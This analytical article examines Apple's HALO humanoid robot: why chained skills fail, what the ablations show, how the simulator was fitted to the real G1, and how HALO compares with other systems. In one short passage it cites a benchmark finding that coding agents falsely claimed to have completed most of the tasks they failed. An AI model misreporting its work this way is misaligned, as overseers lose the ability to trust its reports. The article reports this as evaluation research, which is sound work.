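If each step succeeded as often as it does alone, regardless of what happened in the step before, the success rate of a sequence would be the product of the single-skill rates. For the door sequence, that product is 0.91 × 0.98 = 0.89.

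| Sequence | Product of simulated single-skill rates | Actual simulated rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, then go to an object | 89% | 71% | 18 points |
| Crouch, then sit | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Crouch, go to a box, push it | 87% | 64% | 23 points |

Hu and colleagues make this comparison for the door sequence and conclude that the steps are not independent. With 500 simulated trials per sequence, the gaps of 18 and 23 points are too large to be due to chance. The 7-point gap is less certain. In the paper's example of this request, the orchestrator adds a walk to the chair between the crouch and the sit. If it also did so in the trials, the product falls to 78% and the gap to 5 points.

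The paper reports success rates for individual steps only for the door sequence. The simulated robot got through the door in 85% of trials and then reached the object in 83% of those. That is a 17% failure rate for walking to an object after a door, compared with 2% when walking to an object is the whole task.

The door step also succeeded less often than usual, 85% of the time instead of 91%, although no earlier step could have put the robot in a bad position. At the usual 91%, the sequence would have succeeded 76% of the time (0.91 × 0.83). About three quarters of the shortfall therefore comes from the walk after the door, and the rest comes from the door step's lower success rate. The orchestrator may have caused that drop, since the single-skill trials appear to have bypassed it, or the doors in these scenes may have been harder.

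All three simulated results work out to a success rate of about 85% per step. At that rate, an eight-step plan, the longest the orchestrator can write, would succeed only 27% of the time. This is a rough extrapolation, because some skills follow each other more easily than others.

### How the robot loses its target

The physical robot failed nine of its 30 trials, and Hu and colleagues explain five of the failures. In three trials of the longest sequence, the robot came out of the crouch facing away from the box. It never brought the box into view, and other objects distracted it. In two trials of crouching and sitting, the robot's pose after the crouch led it to try to sit on a sofa to its right instead of on the chair.

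The simulated robot had similar trouble with doors. The door's position varied between scenes, so the robot came out facing different directions, and sometimes the object it was supposed to walk to was outside the camera's view.

In all these cases, according to Hu and colleagues, the robot could not see its target when it began the next step. Anything more than about 60 degrees to the left or right is outside the head camera's view. The G1's 29 joints are in its legs, waist and arms, so it has to turn at least its upper body to look elsewhere.

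The motion generator's training walks all begin with the target in view, so it never learned what to do when the target is out of view. It also has no way to report that it can't find the target, and produces five seconds of movement whatever the image contains. If the instruction is "sit down on the chair" and the image contains a sofa but no chair, heading for the sofa is a reasonable guess.

### A finished step can be a bad starting point

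A robot can finish a crouch facing the wrong way and still succeed under both the success criteria and the orchestrator's prompt. Under the prompt's rules, a crouch is done when the robot is "out the far side and upright", and a side-step is done when the robot is through the gap. Neither rule mentions the next target, whereas the rules for walking to a chair or a box require that object to be close and in view.

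Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, describe the general problem. A skill can meet its own goal and still leave the robot in a state from which the next skill can't start. In one of their examples, a robot opens a door and this moves its next target out of view. In their simulated household, selected skills succeeded 77 to 100% of the time from clean starting positions, but the robot completed on average only 19.5% of the steps in whole chores. Those chores had 4 to 26 steps and involved handling objects, so they were much harder than HALO's sequences.

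Rui and colleagues propose checking both that the current step is complete and that the robot is ready for the next one. When they required the robot to be within arm's reach of an object before moving on, it made 25 more attempts to get into position and completed one chore it had previously failed, turning on a radio. Poor control was still the most common cause of failure. A similar check in HALO could detect when the robot finishes a crouch facing the wrong way, but the robot would still need a way to turn around.

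*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), a study of AI agents that repeatedly revise a robot's skills, found that the step where a chain fails is often not the one that needs fixing. As a result, the agents sometimes spent many rounds repairing the wrong kind of skill. In HALO's case, the robot fails while walking to the box, but training on more walks like those already in its data probably wouldn't help.

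A better remedy might be to train each skill from the positions where the previous one ends. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, did this with a simulated robot arm. They ran each trained skill 500 times, saved the simulator's state after each success, and started training the next skill from those states. Apple could likewise start its training walks from the poses in which crouches and door passages end. If the target is out of view, the example movement would have to begin with a turn, and a single image doesn't show which way to turn. The robot could still learn a simple habit, such as always turning left until the target appears.

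### What retrying and asking can repair

The orchestrator can retry a step, insert another one or ask the operator for help. Retrying makes sense if the robot has stopped two metres short of a box still in front of it. The prompt recommends retrying only "while the goal is still ahead and reachable". If the box is behind the robot, a retry gives the motion generator the same instruction and nearly the same image. The new plan may differ slightly because it starts from different random noise, but the robot would find the box only by luck.

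Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, measured how much retrying helps a simulated robot arm. The arm's skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when used alone. In the ten sequences where chaining reduced success the most, only 7.6% of attempts completed all three skills. Moving the arm back to its starting position and retrying raised this to 12.9%. A system that first returned drawers and displaced objects to their earlier positions raised it to 26.5%.

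The arm failed mainly because earlier skills had changed the scene. With HALO, the furniture is where it should be, but the robot is facing the wrong way. Repeating the failed skill doesn't correct this, though it should be easier to correct than a changed scene. Inserting a different subtask probably wouldn't help either, because none of the 11 available subtasks turns the robot toward something it can't see.

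Asking the operator for help is more promising. The prompt lists losing sight of the target as a reason to ask, and a person could then move the box into view or, if the robot can already see them, have it follow them until it faces the box. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the orchestrator asked for help in any failed trial, or whether a trial completed with help would have counted as a success.

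All these options depend on the orchestrator detecting that something has gone wrong. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 vision-language models could tell from recordings of robots handling objects whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did well when they could judge by which object had moved, but were close to guessing when success depended on contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer that the robot had succeeded.

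HALO's orchestrator was not among the 13 models, and a missing box is probably easier to detect than a loose grip. The sofa is a harder case because once the robot has sat down, its camera faces away from the seat and its pelvis may be at a normal sitting height, so the orchestrator has little evidence that the robot is on the wrong piece of furniture.

*RUIBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, also gives reason to doubt that retries are enough. The coding agent Claude Code claimed to have completed 82.1% of the tasks it had failed, and Codex claimed the same for 70.9% of its failures. Automatic retries made these false claims less common but didn't increase the number of tasks completed. A separate judge that examined only the final images was more useful for detecting the errors, recognizing 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

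### Searching, remembering and touching

Hu and colleagues suggest adding two recovery behaviours, searching and turning in place. Turning in place shouldn't be hard to add, because KIMODO already generates a turn for every sitting episode. The orchestrator's checks are slow, but it could still start the turn and end it when the target appears.

Suppose the robot turns at 30 degrees per second, a made-up speed. In the worst case, the orchestrator needs two checks, or 2.92 seconds, to react to the box, and the robot turns another 88 degrees in that time. The box moves from 60 degrees on one side of the image's center to 28 degrees on the other, so it is still in view. At 45 degrees per second, the robot would turn too far and lose the box again.

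A robot can also learn to search without an orchestrator. *DAVIS* (2026) trains a football-playing humanoid by reinforcement learning, penalizing it when the ball has been out of view for more than half a second and when it moves too fast without seeing the ball. The robot learns to turn its head and body until it finds the ball again. HALO's motion generator learns by imitation, so it would need examples of a robot searching.

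*HALOMI* (2026), which describes a different humanoid system, tests how much looking around matters. When the researchers disabled the robot's neck control, its success at putting a towel in a basket fell from 80% to 10%. The robot could often still pick up the towel, but then it couldn't search for the basket. Part of the drop probably has another cause, because success also fell from 85% to 20% on a bread task that shouldn't require the robot to move its head.

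Searching would be faster if the robot remembered where it had last seen the target. *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes how many robot controllers make a "view-bound assumption" that the object named in an instruction is visible when the robot has to act. The paper's system keeps a spatial memory and scans the surroundings when it can't find the target in the current view.

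HALO also makes the view-bound assumption, although its orchestrator already receives the direction the robot is facing. If the orchestrator also recorded the direction of the box before the robot crouched, it could work out roughly which way the robot should turn afterward.

However, memory may not be enough for long tasks. In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a G1 a high-level system that remembers recent observations and reviews the outcome of its actions. The robot passed 92% of trials that tested a single capability, 72% of trials that combined capabilities, and 63.3% of complete tasks. These tasks differ too much from HALO's for a direct comparison, but success still fell as the tasks became longer.

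HALO also has no sense of touch, so it can't feel whether an object it can't see is still there. Hu and colleagues suggest adding touch sensors, which could help when the object is against the robot's body, such as a seat behind it or a box slipping from one hand. The robot would still have to turn around and look to find a box on the other side of the room.

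## Controlled experiments: which parts matter

To find out which parts of HALO matter for its success, Apple's team ran ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a system and keep the rest the same. They tested seven altered versions of HALO at sitting down, with ten trials in each of 100 held-out virtual rooms. The full system succeeded in 84% of trials.

| Part | Version | Success at sitting | Change |
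|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1,000 rooms, training-time joining, flow matching, depth images | 84% | |
| Training rooms | 100 rooms | 81% | −3 |
| | 10 rooms | 64% | −20 |
| | 1 room | 43% | −41 |
| Joining of plans | Inference-time method | 66% | −18 |
| | None | 24% | −60 |
| Plan decoder | Direct prediction (regression) | 19% | −65 |
| Motion tracker | No depth images | 74% | −10 |

With 1,000 trials per version, the margin of error is about 2 to 3 points if the trials are independent, so most of these drops are too large to be due to chance. The drops don't measure each part's share of the success, though, because the largest drops for the four parts add up to 176 points, more than twice the full system's 84% success rate.

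Sitting is a sensible skill to test because it had one of the two lowest success rates in simulation, which leaves room to measure improvement. But it requires the robot to turn away from the target and shift its weight onto it, so the results may not apply to simply walking toward a trash bin.

### From one room to a thousand

In the first experiment, the team kept the example movements the same and changed only the number of rooms it placed them in. Even the version trained in a single room succeeded in 43% of trials in unfamiliar rooms. The frozen vision-language model's existing knowledge of chairs probably helped.

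Of the 41 points gained between 1 room and 1,000, 38 had already come by 100 rooms. The last 3 points could be due to chance. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000) = 0.017

or 1.7 points. The gain is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Training also involves chance, so a second model trained on the same rooms might score slightly differently. Hu and colleagues report only one result per version.

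The slowdown is also clear from the failure rates, which were 57%, 36%, 19% and 16%. The first two tenfold increases in rooms cut failures by 37% and 47%, but the third cut them by only 16%.

The "1,000 homes" in the headlines therefore improved sitting only slightly over 100 rooms. Generating the other 900 rooms and baking their lighting took up to 6,500 GPU-hours, or about $18,000 at $2.74 an hour to rent. Going from 1,000 rooms to 10,000 would cost about $180,000 at the same rate. If that also cut failures by 16%, success would rise from 84% to between 86% and 87%. This experiment gives little reason to expect that adding more rooms would improve success much.

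Extra training rooms might still matter more in real homes. The test rooms came from the same generator as the training rooms, and 100 rooms may cover most of what that generator produces. Testing the 100-room version on the physical robot would help show whether this is the case, but the paper reports no such trial.

### Other evidence on scene variety

In 2022, more virtual houses still looked like a reliable way to improve a robot. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, trained simulated robots to search for objects in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated houses. They then tested the robots in four sets of scenes:

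| Test scenes | 10 houses | 100 houses | 1,000 houses | 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-iTHOR (rooms made by artists) | 28.7% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 64.9% |
| RoboTHOR (apartments with wall panels) | 8.5% | 20.9% | 33.1% | 44.5% |
| ArchitecTHOR (houses made by artists) | 11.3% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 27.0% |
| HM3D (scans of real buildings) | 1.6% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 9.7% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training houses added 10 to 12 points on three of the four sets. Two differences from HALO may explain why the gains continued. These robots had to search for their targets in houses with up to ten rooms, so they needed experience with many floor plans. The test scenes also didn't come from the generator that made the training houses, so extra houses had more variety left to cover. But in the scans of real buildings, training on 10,000 houses worked no better than training on 100.

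*Phone2Proc* (Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues, 2022), a second project from the same year, found that which rooms a robot trains in can matter more than how many. The researchers scanned five real spaces with a phone, using Apple's RoomPlan software, and generated 1,000 variations of each. A wheeled robot with extra training in these variations found its target in 70.7% of real-world trials, compared with 34.7% after extra training in generic houses.

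The variations mattered too. In one apartment, a model trained on a single exact replica did as well as the one trained on variations. But it failed when someone moved an object by 1.5 metres, because it had memorized where everything was.

HALO is meant for rooms that nobody has scanned, so its designers can't copy this method directly, but they could still choose more relevant rooms for training. The training set lacks kitchens and hallways, and adding a few hundred of them might help a household robot more than adding another thousand living rooms, offices and bedrooms.

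Results from 2026 differ on whether adding more variety keeps helping. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, trained controllers for small sidewalk robots on recordings from up to 153 real locations and tested them on routes in four countries. When they varied the number of locations, each doubling cut failures by about 15%, with no sign of levelling off at 64 locations. More hours of recordings from the same locations made almost no difference.

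At that rate, a tenfold increase in locations cuts failures by 41%. HALO's first two tenfold increases had about the same effect, but the third had a much smaller one. New locations on real streets across different continents probably keep adding new kinds of scenes for longer than new rectangular rooms that a program furnishes from a fixed set of rules.

Results from other simulators look more like HALO's. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), a robot trained in 5 virtual kitchens succeeded in 29.6% of trials in new kitchens. With 25 kitchens it succeeded in 39.6%, and with 2,500 in 44.7%, so the hundredfold increase added only about 5 points. The 2,500 kitchens combine 50 layouts with 50 visual styles, so they are less varied than 2,500 separately designed kitchens would be.

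*MolmoB0T* (2026) reports an even weaker effect. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, training a robot arm in more virtual environments made little difference to how well it picked up objects. The researchers suggest that their pretrained vision model already handles unfamiliar backgrounds. The same could be true of HALO's frozen encoder. The researchers also note that each environment has several rooms, so a test with fewer environments might show a clearer effect.

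The kind of variety also matters. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, found that robots got better at unfamiliar tasks when their training tasks required many different solution strategies. HALO's extra rooms change what the camera shows, but every version learned from the same sitting movements. If the remaining failures come from the turn or the descent onto the seat, training in more rooms won't fix them.

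### Joining matters more than the number of rooms

HALO replaces its motion plan about three times a second. When nothing joined one plan to the next, the intended movement jumped at each switch and success at sitting fell to 24%, lower than the full system achieved when trained in a single room.

The inference-time method, which corrects each new plan while the network is producing it, reached 66%. Hu and colleagues blame its inexact joins and its extra computing time, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

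In Black and colleagues' tests on robot arms, the two methods did about equally well. The gap may be larger in HALO because a humanoid has to keep its balance. A small jump in the plan that might only shake an arm can make a humanoid stumble.

The version without joining also lacked the committed frames, which show the decoder whether the robot is walking, turning or already lowering itself. Without them, a new plan made while the robot has its back to the chair could restart the task.

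A further experiment could give the decoder the robot's current pose and speed without making the plans match. If success recovered, the missing information would be the main problem, but if it stayed low, the main problem would be the jumps between plans.

### Flow matching or direct prediction

The largest drop in success, from 84% to 19%, came from replacing flow matching with regression, in which the network predicts one plan directly. But this change also removed HALO's method of joining plans, which copies finished frames into a plan that is still partly noise. A regression network has no such intermediate stage, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their regression version lost continuity between plans.

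The flow-matching version that also had no joining is a fairer comparison. It scored 24%, which narrows the gap from 65 points to 5. That is still about 2.7 standard errors, so flow matching probably has some advantage of its own, but most of the 65-point drop could come from the missing joins.

Flow matching may also matter more once the plans join smoothly. The experiment doesn't test this because it has no regression version with joining. In principle, the team could build one by giving a regression network the 15 committed frames as an extra input and having it predict the other 135.

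The regression version appears weak in situations unlike its training data. There, its plans kept the rough path of the pelvis but lost the detail of the joints, so the feet slid. One would expect this from a network that averages many possible movements, but Hu and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, or learning the training examples too closely.

When Suomela and colleagues compared several designs on their sidewalk robots, however, simple regression models had the highest average success, slightly ahead of diffusion and flow matching. They suspect that the more flexible models also learned the noise in recordings from amateur operators and cheap sensors. The robots need only a forward speed and a turning speed, so averaging several reasonable movements probably does less harm than it would in a whole-body plan.

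### Depth images for the tracker

Without depth images, the motion tracker had to rely on the plan and the robot's sense of its own body. The success rate for sitting down fell from 84% to 74%, so the robot can evidently still do it most of the time without them, at least in simulation.

Hu and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the tracker adjusts to shapes the plan didn't account for. The success rates are consistent with that, but they don't show what the tracker used the images for. It might have used them to correct the robot's approach to the chair, or only to avoid other furniture on the way.

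The paper also doesn't say whether the team trained a new tracker without depth images or withheld them from the finished one. A network trained with depth images may do badly without them, even if one trained without them would have managed. In that case, the 10-point drop would overstate the camera's value.

Depth images could be more valuable for other skills. A robot crawling under a table has to keep its back and arms clear of the tabletop and legs, and a plan a few centimetres off could cause a collision. Crawling without depth images would be a useful next test.

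### What the team left unchanged

No experiment changes the orchestrator, so its effect on the chained tasks is unknown. The team could measure it by having a person choose each subtask and comparing the results.

The filter lets some flawed movements through. A simple way to test their effect would be to train a second model only on the episodes that passed every hard check. If success rose, using cleaner examples would be an easier way to improve the model than adding more rooms.

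Domain randomization is harder to evaluate in simulation, because removing it might not hurt performance there and could even improve it. A useful comparison would need the physical robot.

Apple's team varied the number of rooms but not the amount of movement data, which is the most important omission for its argument. Every experiment used the full set of movements, so nobody knows whether 5 hours of sitting examples would have worked as well as 50, or whether 500 would work better. *Physical AI* describes the advantage of diversity over volume as the most consistent finding in robot learning, though it adds that controlled studies are rare. In *MolmoB0T*, however, a robot arm improved as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000 in the same 5,000 environments.

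The closest evidence comes from *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also used a Unitree G1 and trained it in simulation to walk to a bowl and pick it up. Success in simulation rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, then stayed at 67% with 150,000. Almost every demonstration took place in a different scene, so the last increase also roughly tripled the number of scenes, with no measurable gain. But the test had only 100 starting positions, so it could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

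Rayyan and colleagues attribute the plateau to the program that produced the demonstrations. The program tracked which stage of the grasp it had reached, but the robot's network received only the current camera images and joint readings, which didn't always show when to switch from walking to grasping. HALO's sitting examples have a similar problem, because the program that made them used the seat's exact position even after the robot had turned its back to the seat.

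Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate on the bowl task from 67% to 83%, using only a reward for success. The same training barely helped the version that had started with 5,000 demonstrations, which peaked at 42%, so the robot needed plenty of demonstrations first. If sitting has reached a similar plateau, training HALO's motion generator this way too, with a reward for ending up on the chair, might help more than adding another thousand rooms.

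## What the engineers observed on the physical robot

All the controlled experiments took place in simulation, but Apple's team also tried different versions of HALO on the physical robot and reported the results in the paper's last appendix. These comparisons are informal. Hu and colleagues don't give the number of runs or a success rate for most of them, and they say they did not study the image encoder systematically. Still, the engineers found problems on the robot that probably would not have shown up in their simulated tests.

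### A quicker robot with a trained encoder

The version of HALO presented in the paper keeps the motion generator's encoder frozen. The team also tried fine-tuning the encoder, which means training it further on new data. They made its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, 100 times smaller than the decoder's so that the encoder would change only gradually.

With the fine-tuned encoder, the robot reacted faster and moved more smoothly, especially when following a person. It probably reacted faster because small changes in the image now affected its plans, which they hadn't before. Saved computing time shouldn't be the reason, because fine-tuning doesn't make the encoder smaller.

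Hu and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder captures what is in the image but not precisely where it is. People standing 39 and 40 degrees to one side produce almost the same output. This is plausible because the shrunken image is 224 pixels wide and covers about 128 degrees, so one degree is less than two pixels. If the 64 image tokens form an 8 × 8 grid, each covers about 16 degrees. A person two metres away who steps 10 cm sideways moves by only about 3 degrees, which may hardly change the tokens.

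The team could check this explanation by training a small network to estimate the person's direction from the encoder's output. If the explanation is right, the estimates should be clearly worse with the frozen encoder.

Fine-tuning most improved the robot's ability to follow a person, but the 360 trials tested six other skills, so there is no success rate for following a person.

Fine-tuning also takes much more computation, because the team can't store the encoder's output and reuse it. Over 50 passes through the 31 million training samples, the encoder has to run 1.55 billion times instead of 31 million, and the program has to adjust the encoder's two billion parameters.

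### What the encoder lost

Fine-tuning the encoder had two side effects. First, the robot recognized only people who resembled the single virtual human in the training data for following someone. With the encoder frozen, the robot had followed many different people despite the same training data, because the encoder had already learned from the web what people look like.

The team fixed this by rendering the same episodes again, with the same movements but many different human models. It made these models with Hunyuan3D, a 3D object generator from the Chinese company Tencent. The fine-tuned version could then follow varied people again.

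A simulated test with the same virtual human would not have revealed the problem, even in unfamiliar rooms. The problem could also affect other targets. For example, if the training data contained only a few kinds of trash bin, a fine-tuned encoder might stop recognizing other kinds.

The other side effect was that the robot began to ignore its instructions. In the training data, an image with a chair in view usually comes with the instruction to sit on it, so the fine-tuned network learned to predict the right movement from the image alone. In a real room with a chair and a box in view, the robot might sit down when someone asks it to push the box.

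To prevent this, the team replaced the image with a black frame in 30% of the training samples. A black frame shows no chair or box, so the network has to use the instruction to tell which movement to produce. It learns where the chair is from the other 70%.

Hu and colleagues slightly exaggerate when they say the network can succeed on the black samples only by using the instruction, because the decoder also receives the 15 committed frames and a partly noisy version of the correct plan. If the committed frames show the robot on its hands and knees, the task is obviously crawling. The instruction matters most when the robot is standing or walking and the plan is still mostly noise. Even so, Hu and colleagues report that the robot followed instructions again after the repair.

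It isn't clear why the frozen version avoided this shortcut. Its decoder learned from the same pairs of images and instructions, so it could also have learned to ignore the instructions. The single-skill trials may not show whether it did, because a robot that ignores its instructions can still succeed when the only suitable object in view is the right one. A better test would put a chair and a box in view and switch between the instructions for each without moving anything.

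Hu and colleagues say they froze the encoder to preserve its general knowledge and to save computation and memory in training. The fine-tuned version with both repairs may still work better on the robot, but they don't report that version's success rate.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

The observations about the motion tracker include more measurements. Engineers usually start from a ready-made virtual model of the G1, based on the manufacturer's specifications. Apple's team found several differences between such models and its own robot:

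| Property | Ready-made model | Apple's G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint stiffness | As commanded | 78 to 90% of the commanded value |
| Delay between command and response | None | 25 to 30 ms |
| Internal battery | Missing | Present |
| Inertia of the hip motors | Too low | Higher |
| Ankles and waist | Simple joints | Linkages with more inertia and friction |

The stiffness matters because the tracker produces force by setting a target position away from the joint's actual position. If the target should produce 40 newton-metres at the knee, the real motor produces only 31 to 36, so the robot sinks lower than it did in training.

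The delay is longer than the 20 milliseconds between two commands, so the tracker sends the next command before the last one takes effect. A knee bending at 5 radians per second turns another 7 to 9 degrees during the delay.

The team corrected the simulator through a process called system identification. They sent the robot prepared commands and recorded how each joint moved, then adjusted the simulated stiffness, damping, motor inertia, torque limits and delay until the virtual joints responded the same way.

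The joint tracking error fell from 26.9% to 10.1%, a reduction of 62%, on recorded movements that the team had not used for the fitting. Hu and colleagues don't define the percentage, but it presumably measures how far the simulated joints strayed from the real ones. The error in short predictions of the robot's walking fell by only about a third. Walking also depends on how the feet meet the floor, which may be why correcting the joints helped less.

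These measurements also let the team use less domain randomization. Without them, the simulator would have to vary stiffness and delay over wide ranges to be sure of including the real robot's values. Hu and colleagues found that training a controller to work across such wide ranges makes it overly cautious. In the final phase of training, the simulated delay varies from 15 to 40 milliseconds, centered on the midpoint of the measured range.

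A simulator that predicts joint movements more accurately should produce a better tracker, but the paper doesn't report how much the fitting improved success at any skill.

### Carpets and slippery floors

The engineers tested the physical robot on wood, glossy laminate, tile, cement and carpets of different thicknesses, with raised thresholds in some doorways. A tracker trained only on rigid floors worked well on wood, tile and cement but had trouble on thick carpet.

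The robot's feet sank 1 to 2 cm into the carpet, and the tracker responded as if something had tilted the robot. For example, if the feet are 20 cm apart and one sinks a centimetre deeper than the other, the body leans by about 3 degrees. Taking a step to correct that lean makes sense on a hard floor, where it could be the start of a fall, but on carpet the foot sinks in again. The robot kept shuffling its feet and sometimes caught a toe while turning on the spot.

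The depth camera probably can't prevent this, since it measures a surface's shape and not its softness. The tracker has to detect from the robot's own movements that the floor is giving way.

The team therefore added soft floors to the final phase of training, with a stiffness between 1.3 and 6.5 kilonewtons per metre. This figure probably applies to each of several contact points under the feet, because if it applied to the whole robot, which weighs about 368 newtons, the robot would sink 28 cm into the softest floor. Assuming eight contact points for illustration, sinking 1 to 2 cm corresponds to 2.3 to 4.6 kilonewtons per metre at each point, which is within the range.

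Smooth floors caused the opposite problem. When training didn't include low friction, the robot's feet slipped on laminate and dusty wood as it slowed down or turned. The final training varies the floor's friction and softness and penalizes slipping feet. Hu and colleagues report that the robot then stood quietly on thick carpet and kept its footing on slippery floors, but they don't compare the number of falls before and after these changes.

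### Smooth commands and real stability

During training, the team saved many versions of the tracker, called checkpoints, and had to choose which to put on the robot. A checkpoint's score in simulation was only weakly related to how stable the robot was in reality. The smoothness of its commands was a much better guide.

The simulator measures smoothness by comparing each command with the one before it. It squares the change at every joint, adds the squares and subtracts 0.05 times the total from the score. If all 29 commands change by 1, which is enough to change each joint's torque by a quarter of its maximum, the penalty is 1.45 points. If they change by 0.1, the penalty is only 0.0145 points, so small adjustments barely lower the score.

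Jerky commands are worse on the real robot because of the delay. When a joint vibrates around its target, the tracker pushes it back. If the push arrives half a cycle late, the joint has already swung to the other side, and the push drives it further from the target. With a delay of 25 to 30 milliseconds, this happens at about 17 to 20 vibrations per second. Static friction, which holds a joint still until the force is large enough to free it, makes the problem worse. Without enough smoothing and random delays in training, the robot's ankles and wrists vibrated audibly.

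Hu and colleagues do not report how many checkpoints they compared or how strong either relationship was. If they compared only late checkpoints, all of which scored well, the differences in score may have been too small to predict much.

The finding suggests that a small improvement in the training score is a poor reason to expect the robot to perform better. It doesn't make the simulated trials worthless, because those trials counted completed tasks in a different simulator instead of using the training score.

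### How much the real world contributed

Hu and colleagues write that HALO transfers to real homes "without ever seeing a real home during training". This is true of the neural networks Apple trained, apart from what the encoder had learned from the web. But the engineers tested trackers in different homes and outdoor settings, found that carpets and slippery floors caused trouble, and changed the simulator accordingly.

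This is ordinary engineering. A team can measure a robot once and use it in many homes, whereas a method that depends on scanning needs a new scan for each home. The team could have to repeat the work for a new kind of surface, though, if the simulator doesn't include anything like it.

A more serious concern is that the paper doesn't say whether the engineers found these problems in the same six environments where they ran the 360 trials. If they did, they may have adjusted HALO to the floors it was tested on, even though no images from those places entered the training data. The team could rule this out by making no further changes to the software and then testing it in places where no earlier version had run.

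### What Apple released

The code Apple published with the paper covers motion generation, motion tracking and orchestration, both in simulation and on a real robot, according to *苹果披露机器人HALO系统，360次单项任务测试平均成功率91%* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Neither the paper nor the reports from IT之家 and 第一财经 mention a licence, trained models or a download of the 162,698 episodes. The licence matters because being able to read code doesn't automatically give anyone the right to reuse it. If the trained models aren't available, anyone who wants to run HALO first has to generate the data, which took Apple 12,000 GPU-hours, and then train the decoder and the tracker. Zhang (2026) points out in *苹果罕见公布人形机器人进展，宇树 G1 背着一台跑千问的 Mac mini* that the Qwen models are open source, so an outside team could download those.

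An outside team wouldn't need a G1 robot to check the simulated results. HALO runs the same programs in the simulator as on the robot, except that the tracker is a different build and the camera images come from a different source. If the team had the trained models, it could repeat the simulated trials, publish the results for each room and test the fine-tuned encoder properly.

To repeat the real trials, an outside team would need a G1 with the same camera and computer. The team might also have to measure its own robot, because Apple fitted the simulator to one machine. Another G1 could have joints that are more worn or a slightly different delay. The randomization may cover such differences, but Apple reports no test on a second robot.

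No team outside Apple appears to have reported running HALO by early December 2026. The commentary by 周, published ten days after the paper, describes only Apple's demonstration. A month is little time to assemble the hardware, generate the data and train the models, so the lack of outside results does not yet suggest that HALO is hard to reproduce.

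## How HALO compares with other robots

Hu and colleagues compare HALO in a table with four other humanoid systems trained without teleoperation: VLK, TANGO, GRAIL and ZeroWBC. All five control a Unitree G1. In the table, HALO has the most training environments and the most real-world trials, and is the only system that carries out multi-step tasks. Several entries for the other systems don't match those teams' own papers, and correcting these entries makes HALO look less unusual.

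### How the other systems learn and perform

In *VLK*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a G1 for one laboratory and one apartment. They rearranged the furniture to get four layouts of each, scanned every layout with an iPhone, and marked the objects and the walkable floor by hand. A program then generated movements inside the scans and rendered the robot's camera view, much as Apple's pipeline does. The robot can walk to an object, turn around, and pick up or put down a box. In the same two places, it succeeded in 198 of 240 trials. It reached the named object in 39 of 40 attempts but picked up a box from a raised surface in 24 of 40.

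*TANGO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is for finding a way through clutter. It adds obstacles to step over, duck under or squeeze past to 578 existing virtual scenes. The program plans a route, generates a walk along it, and edits the walk so that the arms, torso and feet clear the obstacles. It then has a simulated robot follow the edited movement, and discards the movement if the robot fails or hits something. HALO's filter checks only geometry and has no such physical test. On the real G1, TANGO succeeded in 12 of 15 trials on routes of about 10 metres, 8 of 15 on routes of about 30 metres, and 10 of 15 with a difficult obstacle in the way.

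In *GRAIL*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get their movements from a video generator. They place a virtual person with the robot's proportions next to an object, use the commercial model Kling to generate a short video of the person using the object, and reconstruct the movement in three dimensions. Because they built the scene themselves, they already know the object's size and the camera's position, which would otherwise be hard to work out from a video. A G1 trained on these movements picked up objects in 82 of 100 trials, with a success rate of 84% for the five objects in its training data and 80% for five new ones. Using a separate network, the robot climbed stairs with 90% success, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

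*ZeroWBC* (2026) describes a robot that learns from recordings of people who wore a camera while their movements were captured. The training data include 300 hours of public recordings and five hours that the team made for its own tasks. A vision-language model generates the whole movement from one image and an instruction before the robot starts moving. The robot succeeded in 244 of 300 trials across six tasks, with success rates ranging from 64% for moving a box to 96% for avoiding obstacles.

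Apple's table leaves out FetchMan, the G1 that learned to walk to a bowl and pick it up. On the real robot, it succeeded in 17 of 30 trials after imitation learning and 22 of 30 after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues write that FetchMan's 150,000 scenes serve "a single reach-and-pick task". That is true of the bowl version, but Rayyan and colleagues also trained a version for many kinds of objects. That version had a 62% success rate in simulation and picked up several kinds of objects on the real robot, though less reliably than the bowl version.

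| System | Source of training data | Real trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 1,000 generated rooms | 360 in six unfamiliar environments | 91% |
| VLK | Scans of two places | 240 in the same two places | 83% |
| GRAIL (picking up objects) | Generated videos | 100 | 82% |
| ZeroWBC | Recordings of people | 300 | 81% |
| FetchMan (bowl) | About 150,000 generated scenes | 30 in unfamiliar scenes | 73% |
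| TANGO | 578 virtual scenes with added obstacles | 45 in unfamiliar scenes | 67% |

### Errors in Apple's table

Most of Apple's entries are correct, but these are wrong or too harsh:

| Entry | Apple's table | The other team's paper |
|---|---|---|
| VLK, real trials | 120 | 240 in the results, although the text gives 120 |
| VLK, tasks with several steps | No | Pictures of the robot fetching and placing a box by following a chain of prompts |
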